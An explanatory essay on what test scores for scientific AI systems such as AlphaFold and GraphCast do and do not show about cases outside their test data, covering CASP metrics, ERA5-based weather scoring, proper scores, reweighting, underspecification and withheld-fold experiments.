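# Scientific AI beyond its test data: what scores for protein structures and weather forecasts leave unproven

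## How scientific AI systems are scored

Scientific AI systems are machine-learning models that predict facts about the natural world that can later be measured. Two examples from DeepMind are AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and GraphCast, which predicts global weather up to ten days ahead. DeepMind trained both on large archives of past data, and in general nobody can say what principle lies behind a particular prediction. Scientists use them anyway because their predictions have mostly agreed with experiments and observations. An output-validated system is one that people trust for this reason, regardless of how it works internally.

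A scientific AI system may beat every rival on the outputs that people have checked. How much they can infer from that about its next output in an unfamiliar case depends largely on how the checking works, especially which cases the assessors had and what they took as the truth.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. A structure predictor takes the sequence of residues and returns each atom's coordinates in space. The true positions come from laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy. Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures.

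AlphaFold's developers also trained it on that archive, so a good match with a structure already in it proves little. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a blind test run every two years since 1994, avoids this problem. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have solved but not yet published, and the organisers release only the sequences. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental structures. The 2024 round drew more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets, according to the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

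The main score reported for a predicted protein structure is usually the global distance test, or GDT. The assessor superimposes the predicted structure on the experimental one as closely as possible, then calculates the share of residues that fall within each of four distances of their true positions. *Making Use of Averaging Methods in MODELLER for Protein Structure Prediction* lists these distances as 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four shares. If 60% of residues fall within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the GDT is 82.5 out of 100.

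GDT can give a low score to a mostly correct prediction of a flexible protein. If a hinge joins two compact halves and the predictor gets both halves right but the hinge angle wrong, only one half at a time can be overlaid on its counterpart in the experimental structure, so the score drops sharply. The local distance difference test (lDDT) needs no overlay. As *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains, it takes pairs of atoms that lie within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure and checks whether the prediction keeps them at the same distance, with tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. A pair whose distance is wrong by 1.5 ångströms passes at two of the four tolerances, so it gets half credit. The wrong hinge angle lowers lDDT only slightly, since most neighbouring atoms are in the same half. AlphaFold's pLDDT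 is the system's own estimate, from 0 to 100 for each residue, of the lDDT that its prediction would get against an experimental structure.

AlphaFold scores very well by these measures. When its second version entered CASP in 2020, the median GDT of the best predictions for single protein chains rose above 90, and it has hardly changed since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say this is because, for most proteins, the predictions already match the laboratory structures about as closely as the uncertainty in those structures allows. Yuan and colleagues found no target in 2024 for which the field as a whole had got the fold (the overall arrangement of the chain in space) wrong.

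### Weather forecasts

An AI weather model takes the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a global grid and predicts their values some hours later. GraphCast uses two states of the atmosphere six hours apart to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses its own output as the next input and repeats the step until it reaches day ten.

Scoring a forecast requires a complete record of what the atmosphere did, which no network of instruments provides. The standard substitute is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs a physics-based weather model over past decades and corrects it with observations in twelve-hour windows, so ERA5 is partly observation and partly model. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark used to compare many AI weather models, uses ERA5 as ground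 truth. Most of the models in the benchmark also trained on ERA5.

The forecast that AI weather models have to beat is HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which computes the weather from physical equations on a grid of about 9 kilometres. WeatherBench 2 scores HRES against HRES-fc0, the set of states from which the HRES forecasts start, rather than against ERA5. Those states differ slightly from ERA5, so HRES scored against ERA5 would show an error at hour zero, before it had forecast anything. Using HRES-fc0 is fair to HRES, but it means that HRES and the AI models are scored against different references. For temperature near the ground, the gap between the references persists at longer lead times. The number of weather records broken in a given year also depends on which reference is used.

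A second asymmetry is that the ERA5 state for midnight or noon, Greenwich time, uses observations from up to nine hours later, which no live forecaster could have. The HRES starting state uses observations from only up to three hours later. Rasp and colleagues cite tests in which the longer look-ahead reduced GraphCast's error by up to 5%. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, an AI model of similar skill, that started from ECMWF's live data, and got results very close to those of the ERA5 versions. The advantage is probably real but too small to explain the AI models' lead on average scores.

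### RMSE, Brier score and CRPS

For a deterministic forecast, which gives a single value, the usual measure is the root mean square error:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2}$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast, $o_i$ is the reference value, and $N$ is the number of places and times. (WeatherBench 2 also weights each grid cell by its area.) If 999 of a thousand temperature forecasts are wrong by 1 degree and one, for the hottest day, is wrong by 10, the RMSE is about 1.05 degrees. If the forecast for the hottest day were also wrong by only 1 degree, the RMSE would be 1.00. The larger error raises the score by only about 5%, though it could matter more than all the other errors together.

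RMSE also favours forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's wind will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, so its RMSE over many such days is 10. A forecast of 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 otherwise, which gives an RMSE of about 14. The forecast of 20 scores better even though the wind never blows at that speed. Rasp and colleagues attribute the unrealistically smooth fields of many AI models to this property, since developers trained the models to minimise mean squared error.

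Probabilistic forecasts give a range of outcomes with a probability for each. ECMWF produces them with IFS-ENS, a set of about 50 runs from slightly different starting states, and the share of runs that contain an event serves as its probability. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

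$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of frost scores 0.09 if there is frost and 0.49 if there isn't. Over many nights when the true chance is 70%, that forecast averages 0.21, while a forecast of 50% averages 0.25 and a forecast of 100% averages 0.30. A score is called proper if, as here, no forecast does better on average than the true probability.

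The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, extends the idea from one event to a whole scale of values. *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) uses it to judge ensembles of forecasts. In the usual notation it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{o\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $z$, and the second term is 1 if the observed value $o$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. At any single threshold $z$ the squared term is a Brier score, and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. Suppose a forecast puts half its probability on 28 degrees and half on 32, and the day reaches 32. Between 28 and 32 the forecast probability is 0.5 and the outcome term is 0, so the CRPS is 0.25 times 4, or 1 degree. For a forecast of one value the CRPS is just the absolute error, so a flat forecast of 30 degrees would have scored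 2. This makes it possible to put deterministic and probabilistic forecasts on one scale.

### Three boundaries

Each of these scores applies to the cases used to compute it. A system's scored regime is the range of cases in which people have compared its outputs with a reference often enough to estimate its error. The training data, the test data and the reference each have their own limits, so a case can fall outside the limits of one and well within those of another. Discussions of unfamiliar cases tend to treat these limits as a single line between known and unknown.

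A model extrapolates when it is used beyond the range of its training data. For AlphaFold, that range depends on what the Protein Data Bank contained when training stopped, and a protein whose fold resembles nothing in that collection lies outside it. For weather models, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) defines the range separately for each grid cell and calendar month. A temperature is outside the range if it exceeds every ERA5 value for that cell and month from 1979 to 2017, the training years of most of the models examined. By that definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records over land, counting each grid cell and time separately. Forecasting any of these records is extrapolation, but every such forecast can still be scored.

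How far a test score can be relied on depends on which kinds of cases the test included and how many of each. AlphaFold works partly from an alignment, a set of related sequences from other organisms, and some proteins have few known relatives. In the 2024 CASP data, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that alignment size had only a minor effect on accuracy, but they caution that very few targets had small alignments, so the analysis may have missed a drop in accuracy for those proteins. Yuan and colleagues, assessing the same round, found that accuracy rises with alignment size. With so few small alignments in the data, neither analysis establishes how inaccurate predictions become for such proteins. In weather, WeatherBench 2 began with a single test year, 2020. Rasp and colleagues consider one year enough for most average scores but too little for evaluating forecasts of hurricanes or heat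 waves.

More testing can extend the range of cases a score covers, but only where there is a reference answer to compare predictions with. Some stretches of protein never settle into one shape, so they have no single set of true coordinates. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, point out that a single static structure cannot capture how the residues in these stretches move. Even the simpler task of labelling residues as ordered or disordered has gaps in its reference data. One benchmark they use leaves out every residue that neither a curated database lists as disordered nor any experiment in the Protein Data Bank has observed in place, so the score does not measure a predictor's performance on those residues.

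The weather example comes from *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026), a study of GraphCast's mistakes that found an error in ERA5. On about 7% of days, GraphCast's six-hour forecast for 06:00 Greenwich time was some 5 degrees colder than ERA5 across the Ethiopian Highlands. The cause was a cluster of weather stations that often reports at 09:00, local noon, instead of 06:00. The procedure behind ERA5 treats the noon reading as a morning one. A quality check usually rejects the reading as too warm, but when it doesn't, ERA5 shows a warm spell that never happened, and a good forecast is scored as a large error. ECMWF's operational analysis contains the same fault, so comparing it with ERA5 would not have exposed the problem. The scores were wrong even though these forecasts fell within GraphCast's training period.

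### Trust without understanding

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has to explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, and under what conditions the argument holds. Engineers have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

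Scored scientific systems come up in debates about trust because they seem to show that evidence about a system's outputs can be enough to justify trusting it. A chemist who cannot explain an AlphaFold prediction can still say how often predictions of that kind turn out right. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which has AlphaFold among its opening examples, develops this idea into a general account of when researchers may believe an algorithm's results without seeing how it reached them. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen had objected that such reliance is blind, because scientists normally depend on people who can take responsibility for their work, which software cannot do. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold 2 as the counterexample to this objection.

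The counterexample is strong for proteins like those in CASP, but it weakens as proteins become less similar to them, and much of AlphaFold's use involves less similar proteins. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that most of AlphaFold's predictions have not been tested experimentally, yet researchers take them at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) is fairly optimistic about scientists' ability to check generative models, but allows that a reliable workflow may be impossible where comparable knowledge is lacking. If a safety case cites AlphaFold's CASP results for a protein unlike any CASP target, its argument for trusting the system depends on an unverified claim about performance outside the range of proteins on which AlphaFold was scored.

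## What a test score says about cases outside the test

A test score is an average over the test's mix of cases, and a model is usually used on a different mix. A CASP round uses proteins whose structures some laboratory had recently solved, while a drug developer may care about a single unusual protein family. An assessor who knows how the two mixes differ can correct the score, but only for kinds of cases that the test included.

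### Reweighting the test error

Let $p(x)$ be the share of cases of kind $x$ in the test, $q(x)$ their share in use, and $e(x)$ the system's average error on them. The test error is the sum of $p(x)\,e(x)$ over all kinds, and the error in use is

$$E_{\text{use}}=\sum_x q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,e(x)$$

The right-hand form weights each test result by how common its kind of case is in use, divided by how common that kind is in the test. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, writes the same identity with a ratio of probability densities, which handles continuous inputs.

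Suppose a model has an error rate of 1% on 900 easy test cases and 10% on 100 hard ones. Its overall test error is 1.9%. If hard cases make up 40% of the cases in use, weighting each hard result by 4 and each easy one by two thirds matches the test to that mix and gives an error rate of 4.6%.

The calculation assumes that the system is as accurate on each kind of case in use as it was in the test. It also requires knowing how common each kind of case is in use relative to the test. This ratio is often hard to measure, but even an upper limit on it limits how large the error can be. If no kind of case is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the error in use can't exceed five times the test error.

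Very high ratios make the estimate unstable. If the same test had contained one hard case instead of 100, that case would have had a weight of 400, and the estimate would have differed by 40 percentage points depending on whether the system got it right. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the same point about training with reweighted data, and adds that the method cannot be used where the original data do not cover the new setting. The paper describes such gaps in coverage as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

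If the test had no hard cases at all, $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio has no value. All that an assessor can do then is separate the covered cases from the rest. With $u$ for the uncovered share of use,

$$E_{\text{use}}=(1-u)\,e_{\text{covered}}+u\,e_{\text{uncovered}}$$

Suppose that 2% of use is uncovered and the error rate on the other 98% is 1%. If the system gets every uncovered case right, the overall error rate is 0.98%. If it gets every one wrong, the rate is 2.98%. The data cannot say where between these the truth lies. The width of the range always equals the uncovered share, so a thousand more tests on covered cases would firm up the 1% without narrowing the range. For errors measured in degrees or ångströms there is usually no worst possible value, and then the error in use has no upper bound either. (Conformal prediction, a method for attaching margins of error to a system's outputs,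 has the same gap, because under a changed mix it needs the same ratio.)

Developers can shrink the share of cases the test doesn't cover by refusing those cases or by scoring some of them. Otherwise, any figure below 2.98% in this example depends on an unverified claim.

### Rare cases in large tests

A test can include a kind of case and still reveal almost nothing about it. Imagine a weather model with an RMSE of 1.5 kelvin on ordinary cases and 6 kelvin on one case in a thousand (a difference of one kelvin equals one degree Celsius). Its overall RMSE is

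$$\sqrt{0.999\times1.5^2+0.001\times6^2}\approx1.51$$

A rival model with an RMSE of 1.45 on ordinary cases and 12 on the rare ones would score 1.50 and rank first overall, even though its error on the rare cases would be twice as large. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. GraphCast forecast temperature more accurately than HRES across all of 2020 at most lead times, but it was less accurate on record-breaking temperatures.

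The obvious remedy is to score the rare cases separately, but then the number of cases becomes the problem. If a system's true failure rate is $r$, it passes $n$ independent cases in a row with probability $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, after $n$ cases and no failures, is the value of $r$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$r_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for large } n$$

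If a system handles 300 random cases without failing, its failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. With only 10 cases, that upper bound is about 26%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.03%. But if one case in a thousand is of some rare kind, a test of 10,000 includes only about ten of them, so the bound for that kind is still about 26%. Lowering it to 1% would take a random sample of about 300,000 cases. A bound of one in a million would take about three million cases of the rare kind alone, which is one reason testing by itself seldom establishes very high reliability.

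Testers can get around the shortage by seeking out rare cases. Zhang and colleagues did this with weather records and found tens of thousands of each type. But the formula assumes that the cases are independent, and neighbouring grid cells on the same hot afternoon are not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may count one extreme event several times. Suppose that 300 record-breaking cells come from ten heatwaves, and that a model gets each heatwave either right everywhere or wrong everywhere. The test then has only ten independent cases. If the model makes no errors, the bound is 26%, whereas treating all 300 cells as independent would give 1%. Real forecasts fall between full independence and this all-or-nothing pattern. Closely related proteins pose the same problem.

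### Definitions of extrapolation

Unlike the cases discussed so far, protein sequences and weather maps don't come labeled by kind, so nobody can look up whether the test covered a new one. Because a test set that developers split off at random contains much the same range of cases as the training data, people often ask instead whether the new case lies outside the training data, but they disagree about what "outside" means.

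One definition of interpolation and extrapolation uses the convex hull of the training data. For points on a flat map, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Any case inside the hull is a weighted average of training cases. A model interpolates when it predicts a case inside the hull and extrapolates when it predicts one outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition nearly every prediction is an extrapolation once a case consists of more than about 100 numbers. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier points unless there are more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ of them, or about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. The reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization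 via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius.

The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network to turn each photograph in ImageNet, a standard image collection, into 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Yet networks of this type classify new photographs well, so the researchers conclude that falling outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

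Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the geometry but not the conclusion. Bonnasse-Gahot finds that the activity of a network's last hidden layer varies along only a few dimensions, and that in this smaller space most test cases lie inside the convex hull of the training data. Even there, being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

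The hull also ignores distance, so a case just beyond the edge counts the same as one far away, and it can enclose large regions with no training cases. A global weather state contains far more than 100 numbers, so by the hull definition GraphCast is very probably extrapolating in mild weather as well as in a record heatwave. That makes the definition nearly useless for deciding which forecasts to worry about.

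The range of a single variable, which Zhang and colleagues use to define weather records, is much easier to work with. Anyone with the archive can check it, and it picks out cases that matter to the public. But it misses unusual combinations, such as a day whose temperature, humidity and wind are each ordinary but have never occurred together. It can also flag cases that are not very different from the model's training data. A temperature that breaks the June record in one place may be normal there in July, or in a nearby valley, and the model trained on those cases too.

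A third approach measures how far a new case is from its nearest training cases. This handles both gaps and odd combinations, but somebody has to choose the measure of distance, and a poorly chosen one may have little to do with error. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested one such measure on radar images. It compared the accuracy of 50 retrained copies of a classifier with the share of test images that lay close to training images in the network's internal representation. The two were significantly correlated for only one of the datasets, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.36. This is limited evidence against using distance, because the study compared copies with each other and doesn't show whether a given copy makes more mistakes on distant images than on near ones.

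Each of these definitions also requires knowing what was in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that image collections scraped from the web cover so many styles that they may already contain the ones older tests treated as unfamiliar. If they do, a model trained on them can pass those tests without extrapolating to new styles.

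### Models with equal test scores

Even when the assessor knows that a case is unfamiliar, the test score may not show how the system will handle it, because a training procedure can produce many different models with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and the case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But in the standard equations, the share of the population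 infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and below 5% with the second. Testing the two versions on more data from the same early weeks will show no difference between them.

Large neural networks have millions of such unknowns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same data with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting values. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

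When D'Amour and colleagues changed the brightness of the photographs instead of pixelating them, the standard deviation of accuracy among copies was only 0.3 points. This spread is a separate problem from the drop in average accuracy, which can occur because the altered images are harder for any model. The spread comes from differences among copies that the training data did not rule out. D'Amour and colleagues connect it to a lack of coverage, the same gap that makes the reweighting formula fail. The training data contained no pixelated photographs, so training did not favour the copies that classified them accurately.

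The result matters for any safety case that must still hold after a software update. A developer who retrains a model and gets the same score as before has evidence that the new version matches the old one on cases like those in the test, but can't assume that the old version's stress-test results still apply.

### Does accuracy carry over to new data?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might let a learner trained in one setting succeed in another without any answers from the new one. The first is that the inputs in the two settings are similar. The second is that a single rule, among those the learner can choose from, works well in both. The third is that the same input always has the same answer in both settings. They prove that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the other two together cannot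 guarantee success, whatever the learning method.

A toy example shows why it matters that new inputs resemble the training inputs. Two worlds can agree on every training case and present identical new inputs, but have opposite answers for every input that training did not cover. A model that is right about those inputs in one world is wrong about them in the other, and the two worlds cannot be distinguished from its data. Reweighting the training cases cannot solve this problem. Ben David and colleagues show that reweighting can help with one task and do serious harm in another that looks the same in the data.

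More data helps only under strong conditions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even with very strong assumptions about how the original and new settings are related, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also identify cases where most of that data can be new inputs without answers, which are often much cheaper to collect.

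These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, and results in practice are often much better. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on data from a different source. On many pairs of datasets, the results lay almost exactly on a straight line once they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.997 for CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and a later dataset made to imitate it. For satellite images from different years it was 0.984. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the models that were more accurate on the ordinary test data tended to remain so.

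This result and that of D'Amour and colleagues can both be true. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and a line can fit such a range very closely even if models with equal test scores differ somewhat on new data. The two papers also studied different shifts, and some of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues report resemble the pixelated photographs. In the clearest exception, models look for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new hospital.

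Miller and colleagues could draw the line relating test scores to scores on new data only because they had the right answers for the new data. Someone facing a new kind of protein or climate doesn't have those answers, so they must assume both that a line exists and that it resembles those found elsewhere.

More recent work suggests that a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data can be misleading. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all the images, accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital system had a correlation of +0.86. The researchers then searched for a large subset of the new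 images on which the relation reversed. They found one with 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which models that had scored better at the training hospitals tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.60).

The two correlations are compatible because accuracy on the full set is a weighted average. If a model is one percentage point less accurate than another on 77% of the images but ten points more accurate on the remaining 23%, its overall accuracy is about 1.5 points higher.

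Salaudeen and colleagues picked the subset because it showed the reversal, so their result shows that such groups exist but not how common they are among the groups a hospital would care about. The reversal is unlikely to be just a product of how they selected the images, because they chose them using some of the models and confirmed the result on others, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The reversal also affected recognisable groups of patients, including those with disease of the membrane around the lungs. Its extent varied widely between tasks. In a set of drawings and photographs of everyday objects, the largest subset with a clear reversal was only 6% of the images.

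Jarvis's (2026) news report on the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model that performs best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations alone do not support a claim that strong, because a tendency across 1,800 models does not mean that the top model becomes the worst.

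The likely cause is that models rely on shortcuts. Jarvis gives the example of a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays and that happens to accompany a certain disease. A model that relies on this marking will score well at that hospital but may miss the disease at one that doesn't use it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the straight lines appear because popular test sets leave out harmful changes like this. If so, accuracy carries over as long as a model's shortcuts keep working, and an ordinary test score can't show whether they will.

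A more promising approach is to use a model's performance under one change in conditions to predict its performance under another. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tried this with up to 200 small neural networks that estimate monthly rainfall from other weather variables. They trained each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one. Separately, they trained it on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that performed better across the change of season also performed significantly better across the change of decade. The relation was unreliable where the climate had shifted too little to separate good designs from bad ones. The seasonal test gives developers a way to choose between designs before future data arrive, but it doesn't tell them how large the chosen design's errors will be, and it has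 only been checked against past climate.

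## Protein structures unlike those in the training data

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from an alignment of related sequences and from patterns its network learned from known structures during training. A protein can have a new fold but thousands of known relatives, or a very common fold but no known relatives. Whether AlphaFold accurately predicts the structures of "new" proteins therefore depends a good deal on whether a test uses proteins with new folds or proteins without known relatives.

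### Related sequences and known structures

Alignments carry information about shape because residues that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose a large residue sits against a small one inside a protein. A mutation that enlarges the small residue spoils the fit, and a second mutation that shrinks its neighbour restores it. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) report that about 98% of such coupled pairs are close together in space.

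AlphaFold 2 has two main modules. The first uses the alignment to estimate the distance between every pair of residues, and the second turns those estimates and the target's own sequence into coordinates. The program then feeds the result back in and repeats the process, which is called recycling. Training on the Protein Data Bank set the parameters of both modules, so a structure in the archive can influence a prediction even if the program never looks it up.

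The first module has little information to use when the alignment contains few sequences. AlphaFold's developers observed that reliable predictions need at least 32 sequences, as cited by Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. Orphan proteins, which have few or no known relatives, fall short of that. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, write that AlphaFold 2 does well on difficult proteins that have no related structure in the Protein Data Bank, but worse on orphans. It remains unclear how much worse, because the 2024 CASP round had few orphan targets.

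Some newer models depend less on alignments of related proteins. According to *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how other molecules bind to a protein, needs a varied alignment for high accuracy, but the similar models Chai-1 and Boltz-1 don't. For proteins with no alignment, the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* suggests protein language models, which learn from large collections of sequences.

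Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, so they often lack relatives too. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* describes a test on designs that keep a common natural fold but have some helices in unusual positions. AlphaFold 2 came within 1.5 ångströms of the designers' intended shape for 56.6% of them. After further training on similar designs, this rose to 97%, although the researchers think the test designs were probably easy given that training. The test compared predictions with the intended shapes, not experimental structures, so some of the apparent errors may come from designs that don't fold as planned.

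### Folds withheld from training

CASP averages don't measure accuracy on new folds separately. *OpenProteinSet* reports a mean GDT of 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains (compact units of structure) from the 2022 round. It doesn't separate domains that had a template (a related known structure to build on) from those that had none. Even a domain without a template may share its fold with an unrelated protein in the training data.

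Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, avoided this problem by choosing the training data themselves. DeepMind had not released AlphaFold 2's training code, so they built a replica, OpenFold, trained it from scratch and matched the original's accuracy. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time, which made it practical to retrain the model many times on restricted data.

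The researchers decided what to withhold using CATH, a catalogue that sorts protein domains into nested groups. The broadest group, class, separates domains made mainly of helices from those made mainly of sheets (strands lying side by side) and those with plenty of both. Architecture describes how the helices and sheets are arranged. Topology, roughly what biologists mean by a fold, also describes how the chain connects them. The domains in the training data covered 4 classes, 42 architectures and 1,385 topologies.

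In the first experiment, the team set aside 100 topologies at random, trained on all or part of the rest, and tested on one protein from each withheld topology. In the second, they did the same with five architectures. In the third, they trained one model on mainly helical proteins and another on mainly sheet proteins, then tested both on proteins with plenty of both helices and sheets. None of the models had access to templates.

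The models did much better than one might expect. OpenfFold, trained on only 5% of the available topologies (about 2,000 protein chains), had an lDDT near 0.6 out of 1 on topologies outside its training set. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median lDDT of 0.62 when it won CASP in 2018. A model trained on a single architecture also peaked near 0.6, and two models that were each trained on a single class scored above 0.7 on mixed proteins.

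Because each experiment had its own test proteins, Ahdritz and colleagues also scored every model on a common set of nearly 200 structures from CAMEO, a service that continuously tests structure predictors. The mean lDDT was:

| Share of the available groups used in training | Topologies | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

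Halving the variety of the training data cost only two or three points in a hundred, while cutting it to 5% cost more than twenty. Some of that loss comes from having fewer proteins, but variety matters in its own right. A model trained on 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. (The CAMEO proteins are an ordinary mix, so the table shows the cost of narrow training in general and not the accuracy on new folds alone.)

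Ahdritz and colleagues infer that OpenFold learns mostly from local patterns, such as short fragments and single helices, which recur across many folds. That fits the errors of a model trained on mainly helical proteins. When it predicted TMED1, a human protein made mostly of sheets, it failed to form proper sheets and misplaced a small helix, but it didn't fail catastrophically.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that AlphaFold simply fails on new folds, but they have two limits. First, an lDDT of 0.6 or 0.7 means a roughly correct shape, well short of the 0.90 that a fully trained OpenFold reached on the CAMEO set, though the shortened training explains part of the gap. Second, the experiment withheld structures but left the alignments intact. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that AlphaFold 2 learns to get from alignments to structures, and that nobody has shown it to work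 where residues leave no trace of having evolved together. A new fold in an orphan protein would combine both difficulties, so OpenFold's results can't be assumed to hold for it.

### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins have more than one correct structure. RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control which genes a cell reads, has a tail that is normally a bundle of helices. When RfaH binds to the cell's gene-reading machinery and a particular stretch of DNA, the tail refolds into a sheet. Lee and Porter estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds like this. (Disordered regions, which have no stable shape, are a different problem.) Fold-switching proteins are hard to predict because both structures have the same sequence and alignment.

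Chakravarty and colleagues tested 92 fold-switching proteins for which both shapes were in OpenFold's training data, and so probably in AlphaFold 2's. They counted a protein as a success if the predictions included at least one match for each shape in the region that switches. Standard AlphaFold 2 succeeded for 11 of the 92 proteins and AlphaFold 3 for 7. AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 on each, succeeded for 18. Together, all the methods produced more than 280,000 structures, about 3,000 per protein, and succeeded for 32 proteins, or 35%.

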